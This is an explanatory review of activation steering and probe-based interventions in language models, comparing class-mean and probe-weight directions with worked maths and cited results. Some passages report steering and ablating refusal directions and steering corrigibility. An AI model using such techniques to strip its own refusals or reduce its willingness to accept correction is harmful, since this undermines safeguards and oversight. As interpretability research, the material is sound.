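# Activation steering and probe-based interventions: how each changes model reasoning, and the side effects

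## Reading and changing a model's hidden states

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its hidden states, or activations, while it runs. These are the long lists of numbers the model computes for each piece of text on the way from input to output. Someone who wants a model to flatter less or reason for a shorter time can also reword the prompt or retrain the model, which changes its weights (the numbers that training sets). Steering leaves both the prompt and the weights unchanged.

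A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from those same hidden states, for instance whether the answer the model has just written is correct. A probe only measures, but its predictions can be used in interventions in several ways, some of which are easy to confuse with steering. Probing and steering both require access to the model's internals, so researchers mostly work with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and mostly with small ones of a few billion parameters.

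### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or line breaks. To write each token, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most steering work relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, whose "heads" copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector by itself. Both parts take their input from a running vector, the residual stream,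 and add their result back to it. At any depth, a token's residual stream is the sum of its embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns this vector into a score for each possible next token.

In the formulas below, the hidden state h is this running vector for one token at one layer. It has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

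The additive design makes steering simple. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at layer 20, it stays in the sum for every later layer unless one of them cancels it. The vector can also affect later tokens, because attention heads at those tokens use the states of earlier ones.

Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Reasoning models (also called thinking models), such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, learn in training to write very long ones. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sort the sentences of such chains by what they do. In backtracking, for example, the model abandons its current approach and tries another, and in uncertainty estimation it states how sure it is. Each token of the chain becomes input for the tokens after it, so a small early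 change can alter all the reasoning that follows.

### What a probe measures

Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Working with image classifiers, Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear classifier to each layer and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They stress that a probe must never influence the model it measures.

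For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe is the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector of the same length as h, and w·h multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products. The offset b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the estimated probability of "yes". The hidden states where p is 0.5 form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it and points towards the "yes" side. So w is both a set of weights and a direction in the space of hidden states, called the probe direction.

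Training a probe requires labelled hidden states. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and appended a true or false answer to each question. They ran the text through the model and stored the activations at the last token with the label. They used a random four-fifths of the examples for training and the rest for validation. An optimiser adjusts w and b to lower the cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the probe assigns the right label a low probability. The language model stays frozen. The problem is convex, so there are no poor local solutions.

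Testing on held-out examples is important because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when each hidden state has thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred training examples.

Labels for reasoning take more work, because a chain of thought can be right at one point and wrong at the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut each chain into chunks that contain an intermediate answer, had another language model compare each answer with the reference solution, and stored the hidden state at the end of the chunk. (They also let their probes have a hidden layer, so some of them are not linear.)

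The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

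Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If nine in ten intermediate answers are correct, a probe that gives every answer the same high score is right 90% of the time, but it does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. However, AUROC only "measures pairwise ranking" (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). A probe can rank answers well and still give a score of 0.9 to answers that are right only half the time. This miscalibration matters when a fixed threshold on p triggers an action.

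A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from hidden states on held-out data.

### Additive steering

To steer a model, a researcher replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The formula leaves several choices open: which layer, which tokens, how large an α. Vitenko, for example, steers only at tokens that end a paragraph of reasoning, and multiplies α by the length of the current hidden state, so that α = 1 adds a vector as long as the state itself. In other papers α = 1 means something quite different, and strengths from two papers are seldom comparable as printed. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gets around this by also reporting the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical hidden state's length at that layer.

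The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They chose a target sentence and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make a frozen GPT-2 produce it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector without this search, by running the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

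A single pair of prompts differs in many respects besides the intended one. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced, averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, say flattering the user, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers record the residual stream at the letter, at one chosen layer, and compute

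v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

over the N pairs, with h⁺ from the prompt that shows the behaviour and h⁻ from its partner. The question is the same on both sides, so its content largely cancels. During generation they add αv at every token after the user's prompt.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so CAA is a case of a more general method called difference in means, which subtracts the mean hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. This method also works without natural pairs. For example, a backtracking sentence has no exact non-backtracking counterpart, so Venhoff and colleagues subtract the mean over their whole dataset from the mean over the passages that show the behaviour.

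A behaviour is steerable if adding a steering vector reliably changes it in the intended direction.

### Four uses of a probe, in a model that keeps doubting

Suppose a reasoning model has to find the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. It divides and correctly gets 72 kilometres per hour. Then it writes "Wait, let me double-check", divides again, gets the same result, checks whether the question could mean something else, and continues like this for a page before answering 72.

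Vitenko studies this habit by finding paragraphs whose first sentence contains a marker such as "Wait" or "Hmm", and forcing the model to answer before and after the doubt. The doubt counts as redundant if the forced answer is right both times, and as productive if it goes from wrong to right. In one geometry solution from the same work, the model calculates an area of 624 where the problem gives 288, then notices the contradiction in the next paragraph, which opens with the doubt marker "But". A good intervention would cut the page of doubt about the train but keep this paragraph.

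A trained probe could help in four ways.

**A probe's weights can serve as the steering vector.** A researcher collects hidden states at paragraph breaks, labels each by whether the next paragraph opens with doubt, trains a probe, and sets v = w with a negative α. At each paragraph break, the software then pushes the hidden state h towards the side of the probe's boundary that predicts no doubt. This is certain to lower the probe's score, w·h + b, because adding αw changes it by exactly α‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Fewer paragraphs will start with "Wait" only if the later layers also use that direction, which the algebra does not guarantee. The push is also the same at every break, whether the coming doubt is redundant or productive.

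**A probe can identify what to erase.** The researcher can remove whatever separates the "about to doubt" states from the others, instead of pushing all states the same distance. The crudest way is to delete each state's component along w, but a newly trained probe may still find the concept along another direction. Full concept erasure edits the states until no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula that does this with the smallest possible average change to the states, using their means and covariances rather than one probe's weights. It is hard to predict how erasure would affect the train problem, because the later layers would lose a linear cue both for when to doubt and for when to carry on.

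**A probe can gate the steering.** The vector can come from any method, including CAA, and the probe is used only to determine when to apply it. A probe that predicts doubt is of little use as a gate, so the probe must instead be trained to predict whether the coming doubt would fix an error. Vitenko trained a probe on that label and used it as a gate. When its score predicts a useful check, the software skips the steering at that paragraph break and the next three. With a perfect gate, the model would stop rechecking the train's speed but would still catch the wrong area.

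**In read-only use, a probe's score triggers an action without changing the hidden states.** Zhang and colleagues train a probe to predict whether the current intermediate answer is correct, and end the reasoning as soon as the score passes a threshold. In the train problem, if the probe works well, the score would be high right after the first "72", and the software would end the reasoning there and let the model answer. The model is still as inclined to doubt its answer, but the reasoning ends before it can do so. The software could also decline to answer when the score is low, or generate several answers and return the one with the highest score.

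### Why "steering versus probes" is two questions

These uses make the phrase "steering versus probes" ambiguous, since a single method can use both. *Inference-Time Intervention* is one of the best-known steering methods, and it relies on probes. Li and colleagues train a probe on every attention head, select the heads where the probes are most accurate, and then steer those heads along the line from the mean activation for false answers to the mean activation for true ones.

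The direction v in the formula can be a probe's weights, a difference in means or a vector found by optimisation. A fair test changes only the vector and keeps the layer, the tokens and the size of the push the same. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a test for these three constructions on a very small arithmetic model, after scaling every vector to the same length. The results can differ because a probe learns to separate two groups of states, and the direction that separates them need not follow the line between their averages.

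The other question is whether to alter the hidden states at all. Some methods alter them to change how the reasoning continues, while others read a score from them and then stop, abstain or select. The two kinds of method have no shared vector to swap, so they have to be compared on outcomes such as accuracy and the number of tokens. The best layer to use may also differ. Nwadike and colleagues point out that Zhang's probe reads the final layer, where nearly all the computation behind the answer has already happened. That layer can still be used to decide when to stop, but it is a poor place to start changing the computation.

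*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. One formalisation it discusses also separates the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a steering vector can change it, so a concept can be decodable without being steerable.

### Side effects

A side effect is any change an intervention causes outside the behaviour it was meant to change. Raj describes the typical case when he warns that a steering vector may shift its target and also damage unrelated capabilities. For the doubting model, the target is redundant doubt, so side effects would include suppressing the doubt that would have led it to catch the wrong area, or making it worse at recalling facts.

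Read-only use also has side effects, even though it changes no hidden state. A mistakenly high probe score ends the reasoning on a wrong answer that the model would have gone on to correct. Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on the purpose of the intervention. A shorter chain of thought is the goal of steering against doubt, but it would be a side effect of a vector meant to make the model more truthful.

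## Two ways to build a steering direction: class means and probe weights

A researcher can build a steering vector from labelled hidden states, such as those taken at paragraph breaks that do or do not precede a doubt. The vector can be either the difference between the two class means or the weights w of a probe trained on the states. These two vectors would point the same way if the states in each class were spread equally in every direction around their mean, but hidden states are not spread that way. In two language models where researchers measured the angle, the vectors were closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

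### Why a probe tilts away from the class means

Δ is the difference in class means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states within a class. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each entry of the hidden state, and the other cells measure how strongly two entries vary together.

A probe gives each state the score w·h. How well the scores separate the classes depends on the gap between the two average scores, which is w·Δ, and on the spread of the scores within a class, whose variance is wᵀΣw. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic method from statistics, picks the w that maximises

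(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = cΔ for some number c, and therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Fitting the labels by least squares leads to the same direction. So does the logistic probe of the previous section, given enough data, if each class forms a Gaussian cloud and the two clouds have the same shape.

A case with two features shows what the inverse covariance does. Let

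Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and Δ = (1, 0)

Suppose the first feature is higher by 1, on average, before the model expresses doubt, but also rises with the length of the chain of thought so far. The second feature depends only on that length, and its average is the same in both classes. Their shared dependence on length gives the two features a correlation of 0.9.

The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]] divided by 0.19, so the probe points along (1, −0.9). The negative second weight subtracts most of the length signal from the first feature. If the two classes are Gaussian and equally common, the probe classifies 87% of states correctly, compared with 69% for the first feature alone.

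The tilt can also be explained geometrically. The states have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal (1, 1), where the two features move together, but only 0.1 along (1, −1). Δ contains equal parts of both directions, and Σ⁻¹ divides each part by the states' variance in that direction, which makes the (1, −1) part 19 times as large as the other. In general, a probe puts most of its weight on directions in which the states hardly vary, because a small difference between the classes is easy to detect there.

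The same tilt is a problem for steering. The cosine between the probe direction (1, −0.9) and Δ is 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Suppressing doubt with the difference in means involves subtracting a multiple of (1, 0), which changes only the first feature. Lowering that feature by 1 along the probe direction also raises the second by 0.9, almost a full standard deviation. A later layer that uses the second feature to track length would then compute with a value typical of a much longer chain. The probe's score would still fall as intended, so it can't be used to detect this side effect.

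The size of the tilt depends on how the researcher trains the probe. Most training procedures penalise long weight vectors. In the least-squares case, this replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and γ grows with the penalty. With γ = 1, the probe in the example points along (2, −0.9), and its cosine with Δ rises to 0.91. As γ grows further, the direction of w approaches that of Δ. Varying the penalty therefore produces a range of probe directions, with the difference in means at one end.

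### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists met the same problem with electrodes and brain scans. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a signal s produces the recorded data x:

x = s·a + noise

The vector a is the pattern, and each entry shows how strongly the signal appears in one recording channel. A backward model estimates the signal from the data x as w·x, and its weights w form a filter.

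A filter can put large weights on a channel that contains none of the signal, so its weights are not a reliable guide to where the signal is. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records the heartbeat alone. The best filter is (1, −1), which gives both channels weights of equal size. In a second example, the two classes differ only in the first channel, yet the best possible classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

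Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern, up to its length:

a ∝ Cov(x) w

For Fisher's probe, this multiplication cancels the inverse covariance, since ΣΣ⁻¹Δ = Δ, so the probe's pattern is the difference in means. Researchers usually use the covariance of both classes pooled together, which changes only the length of the result. In the two-feature example, the conversion takes (1, −0.9) back to (0.19, 0). Brain researchers still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings because raw weights can point to sources with no relevant signal.

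Haufe and colleagues illustrate the two needs with a surgeon, who has to know where a brain function is located before cutting, and a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, which only has to decode the patient's intention accurately. Steering is closer to the surgeon's problem because it aims to change a hidden state the way the concept itself does. The filter is the better choice for a gate or an early stop, which only has to detect the concept.

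However, a pattern describes how a concept shows up in hidden states, and the effect of steering also depends on what later layers compute from those states. Suppose the later layers subtract 0.9 times the second feature from the first, as the probe does. A push of length 1 along the probe direction would then change their result by 1.35, while a push of the same length along Δ would change it by only 1. Because the better steering vector depends on what the later layers compute, it has to be found by experiment.

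### The angle between the two in language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the angle for 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 reasoning tasks, three late layers and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Each probe predicts whether a hidden state from a chain of thought contains enough information to produce the correct answer. To label each state, they ran the same question again with a prompt that asked for the answer without any steps, and replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last token with a copy of the state from the chain of thought. They labelled the state "recovering" if this second run answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

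The probes worked well as classifiers, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen for held-out questions, but their weights pointed in a very different direction from the pattern. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 on Llama and 0.23 on Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The two are still clearly related, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine very close to 0. But only about 9% of the squared length of a steering vector built from these weights would lie along the pattern on Llama, and about 5% on Qwen.

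The pattern and the difference in means, Δ, had a median cosine of 0.99. The algebra leads us to expect this, so the result confirms the calculation but doesn't add evidence that class means steer better. The training procedure may also account for part of the angle between the probe weights and Δ. Mehrafarin and Konstas rescaled every entry of the hidden state to unit variance before fitting, then converted the weights back. Even with a very strong penalty, a probe trained this way would point along Δ with each entry divided by the variance of the matching hidden-state entry, rather than along Δ itself.

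The weights were also less stable than the pattern or the difference in means. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that agreed least. The median cosine of this pair was 0.82 on Llama and 0.84 on Qwen for the weights, and 0.99 for the pattern and the difference in means. Any two versions share about three quarters of their training questions, so weights from two separate datasets would probably agree even less. The inverse covariance is a likely cause, because dividing by small variances magnifies small estimation errors. For their own interventions, Mehrafarin and Konstas build a separate direction for each question from means.

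### Inference-time intervention: probes choose the heads, means choose the direction

Li and colleagues had to choose between the two directions in 2023. Their method, inference-time intervention, combines a probe with class means in four steps.

1. They train a probe on the output of every attention head, with the true and false answers from TruthfulQA as the two classes.
2. They rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on validation data. In LLaMA-7B many heads score no better than chance, and the best one, in the 14th layer, reaches 83.3%. They keep the top 48.
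3. For each of these heads they compute the direction θ of the difference in means, pointing towards the true answers, and the standard deviation σ of the outputs along it.
4. At each token the model generates, they add ασθ to the output of each selected head.

Because the model multiplies the output of its attention heads by a fixed matrix before adding it to the residual stream, the whole intervention is equivalent to adding one constant vector per layer, as in ordinary additive steering.

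Li and colleagues also tried the probe's weights and a random direction as θ. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model cannot do well by declining to comment. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with the random direction, 34.8% with the probe weights and 42.3% with the difference in means. Because they searched for the best strength for each direction, too small an α is unlikely to explain the probe weights' low score. The difference in means also changed the model's next-token probabilities more, with a divergence from the unsteered model of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe weights.

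Using probes to choose the heads still helped a lot. When Li and colleagues shifted all the heads instead of the 48 best, the score fell from 42.3% to 35.4%, nearly as low as with probe weights on the selected heads. They concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. The experiment was small by current standards, with one early 7-billion-parameter model, one dataset of common misconceptions, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models as judges. But it set a precedent for using probes to choose where to intervene and class means to choose the direction.

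### What "optimal" means for the difference in means

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, start from an ideal dataset in which each positive state equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*, so the difference in means recovers v* exactly. They contrast this with methods that use the first principal component, the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. Some researchers compute it from the differences between partners, but in the ideal dataset these differences are all identical, so they have no direction of greatest variation. Others compute it from the hidden states themselves, so it follows whatever varies most in the data, which could be the topic of the questions. In real data on corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), Im and Li found that the positive and negative states differed along a line almost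 perpendicular to the principal component.

A logistic probe starts out in the right direction. If w is zero at the beginning of training, the first step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w = (η/4N) (Σh⁺ − Σh⁻)

where the sums run over the N pairs. This has exactly the direction of the difference in means. The reason is that a probe with zero weights assigns a probability of 0.5 to every state, so all examples influence the first step equally. Later, the examples that the probe already classifies confidently count for less, and w can turn away. The number of training steps thus has a similar effect to the penalty: a probe stopped early stays close to Δ.

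Im and Li also prove a theorem. For any distribution of pairs with finite means, the constant vector v that minimises the expected value of

‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

is the difference in means. The proof is short, because the expression is quadratic in v and its derivative is zero when v equals the average difference. On this basis they call the difference in means optimal. The result is narrower than the word suggests, since it concerns how close the steered negative states come to their positive partners, and the text that the model goes on to write does not appear in it.

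Im and Li's experiments are therefore stronger evidence. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13 towards seven behaviours, including refusal, self-awareness and wealth seeking. On multiple-choice questions, steering with the difference in means produced the highest average probability of the target answer for all seven. This probability was 87.5% for refusal, compared with 79.2% using probe weights, and 64.9% for self-awareness, compared with 40.3%. Results were more mixed for free-form answers, where GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings for forward and backward steering. The difference in means produced the larger contrast for four behaviours and the probe weights for three. For corrigibility, the contrast was 7.6 points with probe weights and 2.3 with the difference in means.

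These experiments do not isolate the effect of direction, because the vectors also differed in length. Following Li and colleagues, Im and Li scaled the probe vector to one standard deviation of the states along its direction. In the corrigibility data, the resulting vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the best multiplier for each vector but tried none above 3, which may have limited how well the shorter vector performed.

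Length could also contribute to Im and Li's most surprising result, which concerns questions on which the model favoured the target answer even without steering. On these, adding the difference in means lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 points, while adding the probe vector raised it for all seven, by between 1 and 12 points. Im and Li point out that the difference in means is constructed to shift negative states to positive ones and doesn't account for states that are already positive. A vector that works well on average can therefore do harm on a large share of inputs, and they recommend more selective steering.

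### Too few examples for a covariance matrix

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) compared the difference in means with Fisher's discriminant in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*. They scaled both vectors to the same length, so length played no part in the comparison, and used them at the same layer with the same strength to change whether a model refuses a request. When they added the vector at every token, the difference in means succeeded on 94% of test prompts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the discriminant on 89%. With Gemma-2-27B-IT, the figures were 92% and 68%.

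Deleting each state's component along the vector, instead of adding the vector, made the gap much larger. The difference in means then succeeded on 72% of prompts with Qwen and 88% with Gemma, while the discriminant succeeded on 6% and 1%. This may be because deleting the component along Δ removes the entire average difference between the classes, whereas deleting the component along a vector with a cosine of only 0.3 with Δ leaves 95% of that difference in place.

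Pham and colleagues suggest that probe-like directions did clearly worse in these figures largely because estimating a covariance matrix takes far more samples than estimating a mean, rather than because of a flaw in filters themselves. They extract vectors from 128 prompts of each kind. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, so its covariance matrix has more than six million distinct values. An estimate from 256 prompts shows no variance in over 3,300 directions, and Σ has no inverse until one adds a small constant to its diagonal, here 0.0001. The inverse then multiplies any part of Δ that lies in those directions by 10,000, even though they show no variance only because the sample is small. The comparison therefore shows that a badly estimated filter steers worse than a mean, but not how well an accurate one would steer.

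Small samples cannot fully explain the low cosines, though. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe on thousands of hidden states and still found cosines of 0.30 and 0.23, although states from the same chain are similar and so provide less information than the same number of independent examples.

Pham and colleagues also prove that the cosine between the two directions is at least 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in any direction. The two directions coincide only if Δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying Δ by Σ changes its length but not its direction. In the two-feature example, κ is 19, so the lower bound is about 0.05, while the true cosine is 0.74. When κ is in the thousands, the bound is close to zero. Adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ reduces κ and brings the two directions closer together, as does the penalty on a probe's weights.

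Both vectors miss some differences between classes. If two classes have the same mean but one has a wider spread, both Δ and Σ⁻¹Δ are zero. HiDRA, the main proposal of Pham and colleagues, addresses this case. It maps hidden states into a larger space with a random matrix and a nonlinear function, adds a difference in means there, and maps the result back. In the test with the vector added at every token, HiDRA had a 95% success rate on both Qwen and Gemma, compared with 94% and 92% for the ordinary difference in means, so the ordinary means already contained most of the usable signal.

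In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise a model during training for relying on an unwanted concept, which they need to represent as a direction. In their tests on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the difference in means also worked better than the weights of the probes they tried. They recommend it for cases where the concept shifts the model's states in a fixed direction and other factors are controlled, because it then finds the right direction.

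The second part of that condition is easy to violate. If most of the positive examples are about medicine and most of the negative ones are about sport, Δ contains the difference in topic as well as the behaviour. Collecting more examples averages out noise that only correlates with the behaviour's features, but it does not remove a difference in topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses covariance to correct the mean-based vector. It compares the target class with several other classes, finds the directions in which those classes vary more than the target does, and removes them from the vector before steering.

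## Why a direction that can be read may not change the output

A probe direction can separate two classes perfectly and still have little effect as a steering vector, because that effect depends on the later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) splits the effect of a steering vector into three factors, any of which can make steering fail.

### The effect of a small push as a product of three factors

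Shafran and Geva measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability m that it gives to a set of related tokens. For refusal, the set could include "cannot" and "won't". Let p be the list of next-token probabilities and r a list of the same length, with a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for all others. Then m = r·p.

A small vector v added to the hidden state h changes m in two steps. First, the remaining layers turn it into a change in the token scores z:

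Δz ≈ Jv

J is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each token's score changes with each entry of h. It depends on h, and therefore on the text so far.

Second, the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, with each pᵢ proportional to e^(zᵢ). The probabilities must add up to 1, so a token gains only if its score rises by more than the average:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − Σ pₖΔzₖ)

The sum over all tokens k is the average rise, weighted by probability. Adding up Δpᵢ over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between r and Jv across the vocabulary, again weighted by p. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

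Δm ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the scores of probable tokens relative to one another. The second, responsiveness, depends only on how probable the concept already is. The third, alignment, ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the concept's tokens are the ones whose scores rise most.

Suppose a reasoning model is about to start a paragraph with "Wait" (probability 0.2), "So" (0.5) or "The" (0.3). The concept is doubt, represented by "Wait". One vector raises the score of "Wait" by 0.1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Its capacity is 0.04, responsiveness is 0.4 and alignment is 1, and multiplying these gives a rise of 0.016 in the probability of "Wait". A second vector also raises the score of "Wait" by 0.1, but raises the score of "So" by 0.2. Its capacity is 0.087, more than twice that of the first vector, but its alignment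 is −0.11. Although the score of "Wait" rises, its probability therefore falls by about 0.004.

Because r contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals √(m(1−m)), where m is the concept's probability. It is 0.032 when m is 0.001 and 0.458 when m is 0.3, about 14 times as large. It peaks at 0.5 when m is 0.5 and then falls, because a probability already near 1 cannot rise much further.

The total effect can depend on m even more steeply, because capacity can also depend on m. If a vector raises the scores of all the concept's tokens by the same small amount δ and leaves all other scores unchanged, its capacity is δ√(m(1−m)). The total effect is δm(1−m), which is about 210 times as large at m = 0.3 as at m = 0.001.

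### The three factors in four models

Shafran and Geva studied 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They took 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", and had GPT-4.1-mini complete each once for every concept and once neutrally. From these sentences they built a difference-in-means vector and a linear probe for each concept, at five depths in each model, and scaled every vector to length 1. They counted a token as part of a concept if it appeared in that concept's sentences and never in the neutral ones. This crude rule also lets in incidental words.

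Most directions had very little capacity. The output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions of a hidden state. These directions also changed with the context. The differences in means had 90.4% more capacity than random directions and 26.4% more than the probe directions. The probe directions' lower capacity fits with probes' tendency to favour directions in which hidden states hardly vary, although low variance is not the same as low capacity.

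To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva steered with increasing strength and recorded which tokens gained probability. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gains went to the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely before steering. Random vectors gave the same pattern, so this limit seems to come from the context rather than the vector. The limit is fairly loose, though, because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The top 2.5% is about 6,400 tokens, which probably covers most words that would make sense at that point.

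To measure alignment, they calculated the direction that would raise a concept's probability most efficiently in each context. The directions for the same concept in two different contexts were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in later layers too. A direction taken from one context was at most 40% as aligned in another as the best direction for that context.

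Alignment can also vary within a single prompt. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva add a difference-in-means vector for "green" at one position and calculate its effect on the next word. The vector's alignment is 0.14 at the final position and 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The predicted effect is 3.2 times as large at "green", even though the final position has the higher capacity.

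They then steered with the differences in means on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the gain in the concept's probability by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment turned it into a loss. These results partly follow from the algebra, because the predicted effect is the product of the factors. That prediction is exact only for tiny pushes, but they confirmed that it also works for pushes of a practical size. They also found that a fixed vector can often have negative alignment in ordinary text. A vector with high capacity and poor alignment changes the output in unintended ways. This may have happened in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), where seven kinds of direction changed a model's answers but not as intended.

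Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, found a similar reversal. They subtracted the mean state after wrong answers from the mean state after correct ones, and added the resulting vector to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model had initially given more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

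Yu and colleagues conclude that such vectors represent how probable an answer is according to the model rather than whether it is correct. To check this, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. On Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still picked the correct answer to 78% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 50% for choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability. A probe for "correctness" can therefore score well on questions the model mostly gets right but be misleading on those where steering would be most useful.

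### Causal probes and dual steering

If probes waste weight on directions with little capacity, one remedy is to keep them out of those directions. Shafran and Geva write capacity as √(vᵀGv), with

G = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where F is the derivative of the softmax. For each concept and layer, they average G over the training sentences, counting effects on the next token and the seven after it. The leading eigenvectors of this average are the directions to which the output is most sensitive. They keep the first 128 and train a logistic probe as usual, except that after every training step they project its weights back onto these directions. They call the result a causal probe.

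The researchers tested the probes by steering continuations of 16 neutral openings. A language model rated each text for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept, and the final score combined the two ratings. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes raised the median score by 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama. Their median accuracy at detecting the concepts was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%.

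These are large improvements over a weak baseline. Causal probes often steered only about as well as the difference in means, which needs neither a Jacobian nor a training loop. The comparison also did not include a probe restricted to 128 directions chosen another way, such as those along which the states vary most. Any such restriction gives the probe fewer weights to estimate, which may make them less noisy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from capacity.

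Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that adding a probe's weights to a hidden state is a "type mismatch", because it treats a rule for measuring the state as a displacement of it. The mismatch would be harmless only if equal distances between hidden states always meant equal changes in the output. Their alternative, dual steering, works on the final hidden state, just before the softmax. Among all states with the desired probe score, it picks the one whose next-token probabilities differ least from the original.

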